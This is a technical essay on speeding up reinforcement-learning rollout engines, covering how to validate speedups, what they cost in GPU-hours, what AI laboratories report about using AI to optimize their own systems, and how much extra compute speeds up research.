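Many decisions in a rollout system involve choosing a number or an option, such as the draft length, the maximum batch size, the share of memory for the KV cache, or the number of GPUs for each copy of the model. A parameter search suits these decisions well because it continues after finding a configuration that works and keeps a record of the best one. In InferenceBench, a parameter search that used no AI beat 15 agent configurations.

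Newer agents might close that gap, but neither of the later benchmarks included a parameter search, so their results don't show how much of the agents' gains a search would have found. It would probably have found some, because agents sometimes changed launch settings. In one RSIBench-Infra task, DeepSeek V4 Flash just lengthened the drafts, and in another, Astra and Seed Evolving changed how Kimi K3 was divided among its 32 GPUs.

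The strongest agents are most useful for writing code, which a search can't do. Astra wrote a new attention kernel for GLM-5.3 and made serving 1.80 times as fast. The best systems in ServerBench combined speculative decoding, latency-aware scheduling and storage of cached text in CPU memory, none of which the starting point included. Agents are also good at getting an unfamiliar engine to run and recognizing which known techniques might apply, and both must happen before a search can begin.

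A team can combine a coding agent with a search over configurations. The agent first gets the engine running, lists the settings that matter and writes a script that times a complete rollout phase. A search then runs that script on many configurations. The agent starts changing code only after this search, and the search runs again after each major change, because a new kernel may work best with a different batch size. The script should use the training temperature, current prompts and the engine's normal number of simultaneous rollouts. It should also save each valid configuration immediately after measuring it, so that the team doesn't lose its best result to a later mistake.

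A two-hour search on all 32 GPUs of the RL-Zero example uses 64 GPU-hours, while one training run uses 1,344, so a 5% reduction in the GPU-hours of a single run would make up for the search. An 80-step ablation uses only 8 to 18 GPU-hours. A search on the same scale would use more GPU-hours than several of these ablations, so it makes sense only if the team plans dozens of similar ones.

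## Checking a speedup and counting what it cost

To check that a new system is faster and still trains the policy as well, a team can go through five stages: fix the workload, time complete steps, replay saved data, compare learning curves, and compare final quality per GPU-hour. The stages that need the least GPU time come first, so that most faulty changes fail before the team has used much on them.

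### Fixing the workload and timing complete steps

The team first lists what the change must not alter. For the training tasks in RSIBench-Infra, Wu and colleagues fix the starting weights, objective, effective batch size, optimizer settings and update schedule. An agent may change the scheduling, micro-batches, kernels and memory layout, and may add numbers in a different order, but it may not skip required computation.

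The benchmark also records how many rollouts, tokens and updates each run completes. A step with shorter answers finishes sooner, so a change that accidentally cut answers from 10,000 tokens to 8,000 would look like a faster engine. Since answer lengths also drift during normal training, both systems should start from the same checkpoint, and the team should report tokens per step alongside seconds per step.

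Wu and colleagues timed complete steps on the original system, taking the median of three fresh starts for their text GRPO task and five for the vision-language one. They caution that a few steps may not represent the speed of a long run, so timing both an early and a late checkpoint is worthwhile.

Tests of isolated components can mislead. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports that prefix caching gave a 1.40-times speedup when separate batches reused a prefix of about 1,500 tokens. It gave no speedup when several answers to one prompt were generated in the same batch, as they are in GRPO.

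### Replaying saved data

In a replay test, the old and new training code process the same saved rollouts, and the team compares their results after every update. The text GRPO task in RSIBench-Infra uses two saved batches of 4,096 answers each and makes 64 consecutive updates. At each one, the relative error is

$$\frac{|x - x_{\text{ref}}|}{|x_{\text{ref}}|}$$

where *x* is the new system's value and *x*_ref the original's. The error must stay below 2% for the loss and 15% for the gradient norm. If the original loss is 0.050, the new one must lie between 0.049 and 0.051, and a single update outside the range fails the whole test.

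A percentage limit on the difference in loss becomes very strict when the loss is close to zero, as it often is in GRPO, so the vision-language task adds a fixed allowance. For an original loss of 0.050, a difference of up to 0.0015 passes and one of 0.003 or more fails. Anything in between is inconclusive and earns no credit.

Wu and colleagues also ran the tests on deliberately broken systems. One never updated the weights, and another used the wrong learning rate. For the vision-language task, they also removed the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. These controls show whether the limits are tight enough to detect a real fault. They also tried a harmless change to check that the test didn't reject everything. A team that writes its own test should deliberately introduce the faults it fears most, such as a shift in the mask that marks which tokens to train on.

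Wu and colleagues state that their tests cover "local numerical behavior rather than downstream convergence". Several kinds of fault could therefore slip through:

- The replay supplies the rollouts, so it doesn't exercise the engine that normally generates them. An engine that rounds too coarsely or cuts off long answers could pass.
- Small errors in a consistent direction can stay within the limits for 64 updates and still add up. The worst FP8 failure described earlier came at around step 700.
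- The gradient norm measures the size of an update but not its direction. Later losses would reveal a badly wrong direction, but perhaps not a slightly wrong one.
- The replay begins from the initial model. Answers later in training may be much longer and run code that the replay never reached.

RSIBench-Infra partly covers these gaps with a reviewer who reads the submitted changes. A more direct way to test the generating engine is to give both engines the same weights and text and compare their token probabilities. Verma does this on 100 to 500 prompts and accepts an average KL divergence of up to 0.05 per token. An engine with an FP8 KV cache reached 7.61. A divergence that large suggests a fault rather than ordinary rounding, especially since Qiu and colleagues used an FP8 cache successfully.

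But a divergence limit of 0.05 is too loose to detect milder damage. In Qiu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts runs, the least accurate router setting had a divergence of only about 0.004. A better limit would be a small multiple of the divergence a team already measures with its trusted engine.

### Comparing learning curves

Qiu and colleagues compared their FP8 rollouts with a BF16 run by plotting validation accuracy, reward, answer length and the mismatch between engine and trainer. A speed test could not have shown that the FP8 rollouts needed importance weights. Checking reward alone isn't enough either. Verma describes a search agent whose training reward held at 0.50 while its accuracy on separate questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

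Random variation between identical runs makes the curves hard to compare, and published estimates of this noise vary widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated programming runs with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most about 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs with an 8-billion-parameter agent differed by about 1.6 points on familiar tasks and 2.0 on unfamiliar ones. Verma's runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points. In an agent experiment reported in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the training success rate ranged from 0 to 94% across 23 runs.

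The noise determines how many runs a comparison needs. If *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *Δ* the difference the team wants to detect, the number of runs per system is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With Verma's 5 points of noise, detecting a 5-point loss takes 16 runs per system, and detecting a 2-point loss takes 99. With 1 point of noise, detecting a 2-point loss takes only four runs per system.

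The same formula can be solved for the smallest loss that three runs per system can reliably detect, which is about 1.1 points if the noise *σ* is 0.5, 2.3 points if it is 1, and 11 points if it is 5. These figures are slightly too low, because three runs are too few to estimate the noise. Three runs per system are therefore a reasonable test for a stable mathematics or programming setup, but they provide almost no useful evidence for an erratic agent. A team should estimate its own *σ* from existing repeated runs before deciding how many new ones to run.

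The evaluation adds its own noise. At an accuracy near 50%, a 500-question test has a margin of error of 4.4 points, and a 36-question test has a margin of 16 points. Verma recommends a 500-question test after a short run as the final check on a faster engine, but a single test of that size can't rule out a loss of 2 or 3 points. Evaluation also takes time. In Verma's multi-turn search runs, one full evaluation took 68 minutes, compared with about 50 seconds for a training step.

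Both systems should process the same prompts in the same order, which avoids some of the noise in the comparison. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance and repeated evaluation for none. The rest came from which data a run drew and from variation that neither data nor seed explained.

Changes that only move data or reschedule work can be tested much more strictly. VeRL's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* explains how to make two runs produce reward curves that match to the last bit. With that setup, the curve after such a change should match the old one exactly, and one pair of short runs is enough to check. Speculative decoding can't pass this test, because it preserves the distribution of answers but not the individual answers. Agents that call tools can't either, because the tools' response times vary and change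 the order in which requests reach the engine.

### Comparing quality per GPU-hour

Khatri and colleagues fit each run's score *R* on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve in the GPU-hours used, *C*:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling the run approaches. *C*_mid is the number of GPU-hours the run needs to make half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If a system runs each step 1.33 times as fast and still learns as much per step, it reaches every score with 1/1.33 of the GPU-hours, so *C*_mid should fall by a factor of 1.33 while *A* and *B* stay the same.

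A lower ceiling is the most dangerous outcome, because the faster system can be ahead for much of the run and still finish behind. Numerical details can lower the ceiling. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, computing the final layer in 32 bits instead of 16 raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, so an optimization that undid this change would do far more harm than good. Three repeated runs of their finished method gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

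The fit can shorten the test. For stable methods, curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the next 8,000 well. But Khatri and colleagues excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores don't yet follow the curve. Their original baseline also became unstable only after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The earlier RL-Zero example lasts 1,344 GPU-hours, so this kind of fit isn't practical for it.

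For such runs, the team can count the GPU-hours needed to reach a target score. In MLPerf, a long-running speed competition for training systems, entrants similarly train to a set quality several times, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*. The averages still vary by roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others, so a speedup of a few percent is hard to tell from chance. Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction* lists a minimum of three runs for large language models and 40 for a medical imaging task.

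### Comparing experiments across an engine change

An engine that passes every stage can still bias a comparison between experiments. Suppose the baseline scored 60.0 on the old engine and a new training method scores 61.5 on the new one. If the new engine alone raises scores by 1 point, a difference that three runs might well be too few to detect, the method accounts for only half a point of the 1.5-point gain.

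*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) documents how far an upgrade can shift results. The developers of PipelineRL moved from version 0.8.5 of the vLLM engine to version 0.18.1 and reran the same workload. Reward, entropy and the share of clipped tokens departed from the old curves early in training. Getting them back took four fixes:

1. The new version returned log-probabilities calculated before temperature and other sampling settings, while the training code expected them afterwards. Correcting this removed the average error, but the curves still differed.
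2. Prefix caching and asynchronous scheduling were now on by default, so the developers turned them off. Prefix caching is harmless while the weights stay fixed, but after an update the engine can reuse results computed with the old weights.
3. They made the engine load new weights in the middle of generation in the same way as the old version had.
4. They computed the final layer in 32 bits, as the training code did.

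The developers chose not to add importance weights until the engine was correct, because the weights could have hidden the fault. Even a difference in kernels between the engine and the training code can reduce reward, as it did for a small model over 100 steps in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*.

Developers can also mistakenly blame an upgrade for an unrelated fault. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a developer of the training framework prime-rl reported that reward curves in an automatic test had worsened after a vLLM upgrade. Several people examined how the new version sampled tokens, but the cause was prime-rl's own code for loading checkpoints. The test takes about six minutes on two GPUs, so a team can run it after every change. Changing one component at a time makes a bad result much easier to explain.

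The simplest safeguard is to keep the engine fixed until a set of related experiments is complete. After a change, the team reruns the baseline on the new engine and compares new methods only with that baseline. If an earlier finding is important, the team can run both the old and new methods on both engines and check that the advantage is the same size on each. The team should record the exact software versions and launch command with every result, since default settings caused part of the trouble in the PipelineRL upgrade.

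### When the work pays for itself

An eight-hour agent session on eight GPUs uses 64 GPU-hours. If the session makes the whole step 1.33 times as fast, a run of 1,344 GPU-hours needs only about 1,010. That one run saves 333 GPU-hours, more than the session used. If the agent needs all 32 GPUs of that example, the session uses 256 GPU-hours, which is still less than one run saves.

Validation costs much more. Three full runs on each system use 3 × 1,344 + 3 × 1,010, or about 7,060 GPU-hours, and the savings cover that only after about 21 further runs. In general, with *v* validation runs on each system and a step speedup of *M*, the number of runs needed to break even is

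$$N = \frac{v\,(M + 1)}{M - 1}$$

Run length cancels out, so the result holds for both small ablations and full runs. If the team already has enough runs on the old system, it needs only new runs on the faster one, and the formula becomes *v*/(*M* − 1).

| Step speedup | One run on each system | Three runs on each system | Three runs on the new system only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 21 | 63 | 30 |
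| 1.20 | 11 | 33 | 15 |
| 1.33 | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| 1.50 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 2.00 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Small speedups therefore take a lot of compute to validate. It makes sense to test each one separately by replay, then put several through one full validation together.

The time 21 runs take depends on the size of the cluster. With 1,024 GPUs, a team can do 32 runs at once, so it breaks even in less than a day and a half. A team with 32 GPUs does one run at a time and needs about four weeks.

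A smaller validation, with three 100-step runs on each system, would use about 700 GPU-hours, which the new system would save over two full runs. These short runs would detect a major fault but not a collapse later in training. The team can then use the new system for a real experiment and watch it closely, keeping the old system as a fallback.

Validation runs can also serve as the new baselines that the team needs anyway after an engine change. If the new system passes, validation has used almost no extra compute.

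Verma requires all five stages only for changes that alter the numerical results, such as quantization. Changes that perform the same computation in a different way need only a speed test, plus a check for identical output if they are meant to preserve the output exactly. This saves a lot of GPU time, but the PipelineRL upgrade shows that a feature thought to be harmless can cause problems when the weights change during generation. A short training run takes little compute and can catch such problems, so it is worth doing even for changes that otherwise need only a speed test.

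If only one session in four produced a usable speedup, each success would take 256 GPU-hours, including the failed sessions, which is still less than one run would save. A system that fails only after three full runs wastes far more, about 3,030 GPU-hours, and the next attempt would need nine more runs to break even. Verma suggests adding 20–30% to any training budget for runs that fail.

**API fees.** In RSIBench-Infra, GPT-6 Astra processed an average of about 25 million tokens per task and Claude Opus 5.5 about 114 million. At an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, the fees are about $50 and $230 per task. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 16 and 76 GPU-hours, roughly the same range as the session's GPU time. Prices differ a lot between models, and many of the tokens are text the agent rereads, which providers often discount. Wu and colleagues' cost comparison leaves out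 the GPUs and the validation, which together are likely to cost far more than the tokens.

**Maintenance.** An optimization has to keep working until it reaches the break-even point, and the published evidence on this consists of individual cases. Verma found that the policy accepted 28% of an EAGLE-3 drafter's guesses. With the same model and drafter on a later version of the SGLang engine, acceptance fell to 0.05% without any error message. Verma could not establish the cause because the original launch settings were lost. The developers of AutoAWQ, a quantization library, stopped maintaining it, and it no longer worked with current versions of the software around it.

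Custom code carries a similar risk. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (vLLM, 2026) reports that training frameworks often have their own code for loading new weights into the engine, which developers must maintain and which can tie the framework to one version of the engine. Standard interfaces reduce that burden, but they don't protect an agent's specialized kernel.

These cases don't show how often optimizations break, so a team has to make its own assumption. If the team with 32 GPUs expects to change its model or engine every month, a 1.33-times speedup would save barely enough GPU time to make up for a full validation before the next validation was due. It should settle for the 100-step test, or look for changes that the engine's own developers will maintain.

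## What AI laboratories report about their own systems

A team with 32 GPUs gains little from an optimization that makes training 1% faster, because it would need about 200 runs to recover the time spent on two validation runs, one with the optimization and one without. A large AI company can validate the same optimization on small runs and then save 1% of the time on a very large run. Google and OpenAI have both used AI to find optimizations for their own systems and have published figures for the results.

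### AlphaEvolve at Google

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves programs over repeated rounds. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the next round starts from the best versions.

AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide up the large matrix multiplications in a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the kernel became 23% faster and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that.

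AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, up to 32.5% faster. The effect on a training step would depend on how much of the step attention takes. If attention took 30% of generation time and generation took 70% of the step, the step would be 1.05 times as fast.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. According to Google Cloud, the new method recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. VentureBeat explains that the spare capacity was on machines that had run out of one resource, such as memory, while another, such as processor time, was still free. The change lets the data centres do slightly more work, but it doesn't make individual training runs faster.

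People still did part of the work. Engineers could read, debug and deploy the scheduling code, and chip designers checked a circuit change that AlphaEvolve proposed for TPUs, Google's AI processors. Google DeepMind says optimizing kernels now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

A year later, AlphaEvolve was in regular use at Google. According to daily.dev's summary of a May 2026 company post, it helped design circuits for the next TPUs, reduced write amplification (extra writing to disk for each piece of data stored) in Google's Spanner database by 20%, and cut the storage space software takes up by 9%.

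Some customers gained much more. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the software company Schrödinger made training and inference about four times as fast for models that predict the forces between atoms. Schrödinger's code probably had more room for improvement than a kernel that Google's experts had already tuned, so a team with a well-tuned rollout engine should expect gains closer to Google's.

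### GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to improve the software that serves the model to users. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives figures for two parts of this work.

Sol rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses in production, looking for computation that the servers could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. The changes cut the end-to-end cost of serving by 20%, so the same budget serves 1.25 times as much. Beforehand, people had trained the model to write GPU code in two specialized languages, Triton and Gluon, and invested in tools that check whether new kernels compute the right results.

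The second figure, a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency, came from work on the drafter used in speculative decoding. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the drafter's size, structure and features. It also launched and monitored the drafter's training, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. The baseline was apparently OpenAI's previous drafter, which would explain why the gain is much smaller than most published speedups over ordinary decoding.

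Sol also helped engineers find uneven loads in production traffic and test new ways to route requests. OpenAI says load balancing "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving, but gives no number. It also gives no number for the effect of a search over batch sizes, cache settings and ways to divide the model among chips. Engineers had previously relied on broad rules because there were too many combinations to test.

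OpenAI describes the kernel rewriting and the supervision of drafter training as autonomous. It doesn't say how many hours people spent choosing targets, reviewing code or deploying the changes, so the reports can't show how much engineering time the model saved.

An article on gentic.news repeats a claim that OpenAI used the earlier GPT-5.5 to make its inference software 20% faster. This figure is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, because the article's description of which parts of the software changed is guesswork.

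### What these gains would be worth for rollouts

None of these figures measures rollout generation separately. They still give an upper estimate if the serving gains carry over fully to rollouts and cost is proportional to GPU time. The table assumes synchronous training in which generation takes 70% of each step. The two Google gains apply to whole runs or the whole fleet, so they don't need to be adjusted for generation's share of a step.

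| Change | Reported gain | What the gain applies to | Runs, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's matrix kernel | 1% less time | Gemini training | 1.01 |
| AlphaEvolve's job scheduling | 0.7% of compute recovered | All of Google's compute | 1.01 |
| Sol's kernels | 20% lower cost | Serving, end to end | 1.16 |
| Sol's drafter | 15% more efficient | Token generation | 1.10 |
| Sol's kernels and drafter | Both gains multiplied | Serving | 1.27 |

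The last row also assumes that the kernel and drafter gains don't overlap, which OpenAI's account leaves open.

The kernel gains are more likely to carry over to rollouts, which use the same kinds of matrix and attention operations as serving. The drafter gain is less certain because OpenAI's drafter works with a finished model, whereas the policy changes during reinforcement learning. Both gains could also shrink for the same reasons as the benchmark speedups for serving, such as larger batches and the need to match the training code.

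Neither company says how many extra experiments these optimizations allowed. OpenAI has reported that its researchers are running more experiments each, but its supply of compute grew as well.

### New chips

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a chip designed for language-model inference. OpenAI says the chip went from design to production in nine months, "accelerated by OpenAI's models". *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a longer timeline of about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer. The two periods have different starting points, so they don't necessarily conflict. Measuring how much time the models saved would also require an estimate of how long the same team would have needed without AI.

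In tests with three open models, the chip did up to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the hardware OpenAI compared it with, and its latency was up to 3.6 times lower, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026). Shan and colleagues, who benchmarked the chip themselves, attribute its performance to designing the hardware and software together.

The number of experiments a data centre can run depends more on a chip's performance per watt than on its latency. If power supply limits the data centre's size, Jalapeño chips could replace the GPUs that generate rollouts without using more power. If generation had taken 70% of each step and became 1.9 times as fast, the data centre could complete 1.50 times as many runs. That is more than the 1.27 times from Sol's kernels and drafter combined, but it requires buying new hardware, and the published accounts don't specify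 how much of the chip's performance came from AI.

OpenAI also serves GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second. Its researchers often run a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning. OpenAI expects the faster service to let them fit several rounds into a working day. This shortens the wait between experiments but doesn't reduce the GPU-hours each one uses.

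### How often OpenAI's agents succeed without help

The accounts of GPT-5.6 and AlphaEvolve describe successful projects, but in November 2026 OpenAI published broader data on how often its coding agents completed the research tasks that people gave them. From August 1 to October 18, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives October rates of 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for those that would take four to eight.

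The other 75% includes tasks that an agent completed after a person stepped in, as well as tasks that agents failed. The summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) wrongly counts them all as failures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. If the same were true of serving code, agents would have completed more than 50% of those tasks, including the ones where a person helped.

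According to the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from the analysis. It updated its method for the November comparison by task length, so these details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can shift a success rate considerably. Suppose that of 100 tasks, agents clearly complete 20 without help, clearly fail or need help on 60, and have uncertain outcomes on the other 20. Excluding the uncertain tasks gives a reported rate of 20 out of 80, or 25%. The true rate would be 40% if all the uncertain tasks were unaided successes and 20% if none were. A serving optimization may be especially hard to judge from a single session because some faults appear only under production load.

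The completion rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy serving tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 30% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall rate is 25%. If people learn to delegate more easy tasks and that share rises to 60%, the rate becomes 40% with no improvement in the agents. If people instead delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, the rate can fall even as the agents improve.

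The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they assigned. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. The gap between 79% and 25% calls for the same caution, since the serving tasks may have been longer or harder than the monitoring tasks. Still, the gap is large enough that a planner should expect to provide much more help with serving code.

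### Why a low success rate can still produce large gains

A success rate of 25% is compatible with a 20% cut in serving costs, because an agent can try many versions of a kernel and the company has to deploy only the best one. If each of eight attempts had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 90%. The true chance is probably lower, because attempts at the same problem often fail for the same reason and so are rarely independent.

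This approach works best when a program can measure the result quickly and reliably, as AlphaEvolve's evaluators do, and less well when a change needs long training runs to validate. The 25% covers whatever serving work OpenAI's researchers delegated, which may include new features and repairs as well as optimizations, so it is only a rough guide to how many optimization sessions would produce a usable speedup.

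Agents' higher success rate at monitoring could also let a cluster run more experiments, without making rollouts faster. If one run in ten broke down halfway through and, because nobody noticed, used its full allocation of GPUs, these runs would waste 5% of the cluster's time. An agent that caught four out of five of them immediately would recover 4%, enough for about 1.04 times as many runs. That would be a larger relative gain than AlphaEvolve brought to Gemini's training, and OpenAI's agents already do well at monitoring. However, the 79% rate doesn't show how many failing runs the agents catch, so a team would have to measure that itself.

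Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate weights tasks by how long people would need for them. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The 26% is a share of work, so it can't be used as a speedup in the capacity formula.

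### What engineers would have achieved without AI

Comparing a system before and after an AI-written change measures the value of the change, but not all of that value is due to AI. Engineers might have found the same optimization later, or a different one that worked as well.

If engineers would have found the same speedup later without AI, AI's contribution is the extra runs the cluster completes in the meantime. In the RL-Zero example, making generation 1.25 times as fast would raise the 1,024-GPU cluster's monthly total from 548 runs to 632. If engineers would have achieved that speedup three months later, AI would have added about 250 runs. If they would never have found it, the benefit would last as long as the code stayed in use. Google DeepMind's comparison of days with weeks suggests that engineers would eventually have found at least some of the kernel gains.

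Published techniques and open-source software also keep improving. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rollouts were 1.37 times as fast with the newer DFlash drafter as with EAGLE-3. A company with an older drafter might gain more than Sol's 15% by adopting a published design, although the models and baselines differ too much for a direct comparison. An automatic parameter search, which beat every agent in InferenceBench, might also have produced some of the gain from Sol's search over serving settings.

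OpenAI also describes two ways it reduced the cost of a task without making GPUs generate tokens faster. It trained GPT-5.6 to do more work per token, and it designed the software around its agents to avoid repeated processing.

To measure AI's own contribution, a company could randomly assign similar bottlenecks to engineers with and without agents, then compare complete training steps after the same number of weeks. Both groups should have the same chips and access to the same new engine releases.

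## Whether more experiments mean faster research

When a cluster completes 1.41 times as many runs, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because researchers also have to choose what to test, write the code and interpret the results, and faster rollouts help with none of that. The gain depends on how much research is limited by experiments rather than by people's time and ideas.

### A formula for the pace of research

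Ryan Greenblatt proposed a formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic:

$$\text{pace} = \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

Labour and compute are multiples of their starting levels. A labour value of 4 means the staff get as much done as if they did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Compute is the GPU time available for experiments, excluding the final training run of a new model. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

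Faster rollouts let the same GPUs run more experiments but leave labour unchanged. If all of a team's research compute goes to runs like RL-Zero, speculative decoding is equivalent to having 1.41 times the compute, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.41^0.45 = 1.17. The team does 41% more runs and makes 17% more progress, so each extra run adds about 40% as much progress as an average run did before. That is plausible if teams already run their most promising experiments first.

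The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, not a fit to data. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for compute somewhat plausible. The gain shrinks further if only part of the research compute goes to reinforcement learning. The table shows the pace of research after a 1.41-fold gain in reinforcement-learning runs, for a team that keeps the same mix of work:

| Reinforcement learning's share of research compute | Effective compute | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.45 | Exponent 0.7 |
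|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, as in Olmo 3's development | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| 100% | 1.41 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.27 |

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. On that basis, research at 1.17 times the old pace would make overall AI progress 1.11 times as fast.

Even this gain would not last. Ajeya Cotra of METR points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A company then needs more and more labour or compute to keep up the higher pace, but a one-off improvement in rollout speed adds only a fixed amount.

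### Complements and substitutes

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can partly make up for a lack of compute, and the reverse. A researcher with few GPUs can think longer before each run, and one with many can try ten settings instead of working out which is best. A more general formula, which economists call a CES function, has an extra parameter, *ρ*, for how easily one input replaces the other:

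$$\text{pace} = \left(0.55\,L^{\rho} + 0.45\,C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*L* is labour and *C* is compute. At *ρ* = 1 the two are perfect substitutes, and research could continue with only one of them. As *ρ* approaches 0, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. When *ρ* is very large and negative, they are strict complements, and the scarcer one alone determines how fast research goes.

The next table shows how 1.41 times the compute would change the pace of research, first with labour at its starting level and then after AI has made labour four times as productive.

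| Relationship | Labour unchanged | Labour already 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict complements, balanced at the start | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| *ρ* = −1 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| *ρ* = −0.2 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Greenblatt's formula | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.18 | 1.07 |

With labour unchanged, the gain is between 1.15 and 1.18 unless the inputs are strict complements. Estimating the effect of one engine improvement therefore depends much more on having a good value for the exponent than for *ρ*. *ρ* starts to matter once AI has multiplied labour and compute has not kept up. If labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, every extra run becomes more valuable as coding agents improve.

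Forecasters argue about *ρ* mainly because it determines how much AI labour alone could speed up research. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, if *ρ* is −0.2, even unlimited AI labour would make software progress only about 30 times faster. The post quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other. Greenblatt thinks the simple formula is close enough for changes smaller than about thirtyfold.

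### The case for compute as the limit

AI has made code much faster to write, but an experiment still needs as many GPU-hours as before. If researchers can now prepare five experiments in the time one used to take, and the cluster can run only two of them, the other three have to wait. Faster rollouts would then lead almost directly to more results. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of a debate about Anthropic's research, quotes one Anthropic researcher who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", so ideas limited that researcher's work as well as compute.

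OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, the company ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but its available compute also grew significantly over the same period.

This is weak evidence about what limits research. The rise could have come from agents that prepare experiments faster, a larger supply of GPUs, or both. The count also doesn't show how large the experiments were. A researcher who replaced one 4,000-hour run with ten 80-step ablations would appear ten times as productive while using far less compute. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to publish GPU-hours per experimenter and per experiment alongside the count.

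### The case for ideas and judgment as the limit

More runs help little if researchers choose the wrong ones. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures the value of choosing well on eight open-ended research tasks. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed coding agent implements them, so that coding ability does not affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 H100-hours. Sherburn defines a researcher as having twice a human expert's "experimental taste" if they need half as much compute as the expert to reach the same score.

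The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best human attempt at each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Taken at face value, letting such a model design the experiments would save more compute than speculative decoding did in RL-Zero. In Greenblatt's formula, 2.3 times the effective compute gives 1.45 times the pace. But the interval is wide, and 40 GPU-hours is far less than most of the runs described so far used. The multiplier might differ for an experiment of 4,000 GPU-hours.

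*TasteVal* also shows how a saving in compute can overstate progress. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. Their performance, measured by the final score, has doubled every 14.6 months, and that trend has not changed. The newer models need much less experimentation to reach a given result, but their best results are improving far more slowly.

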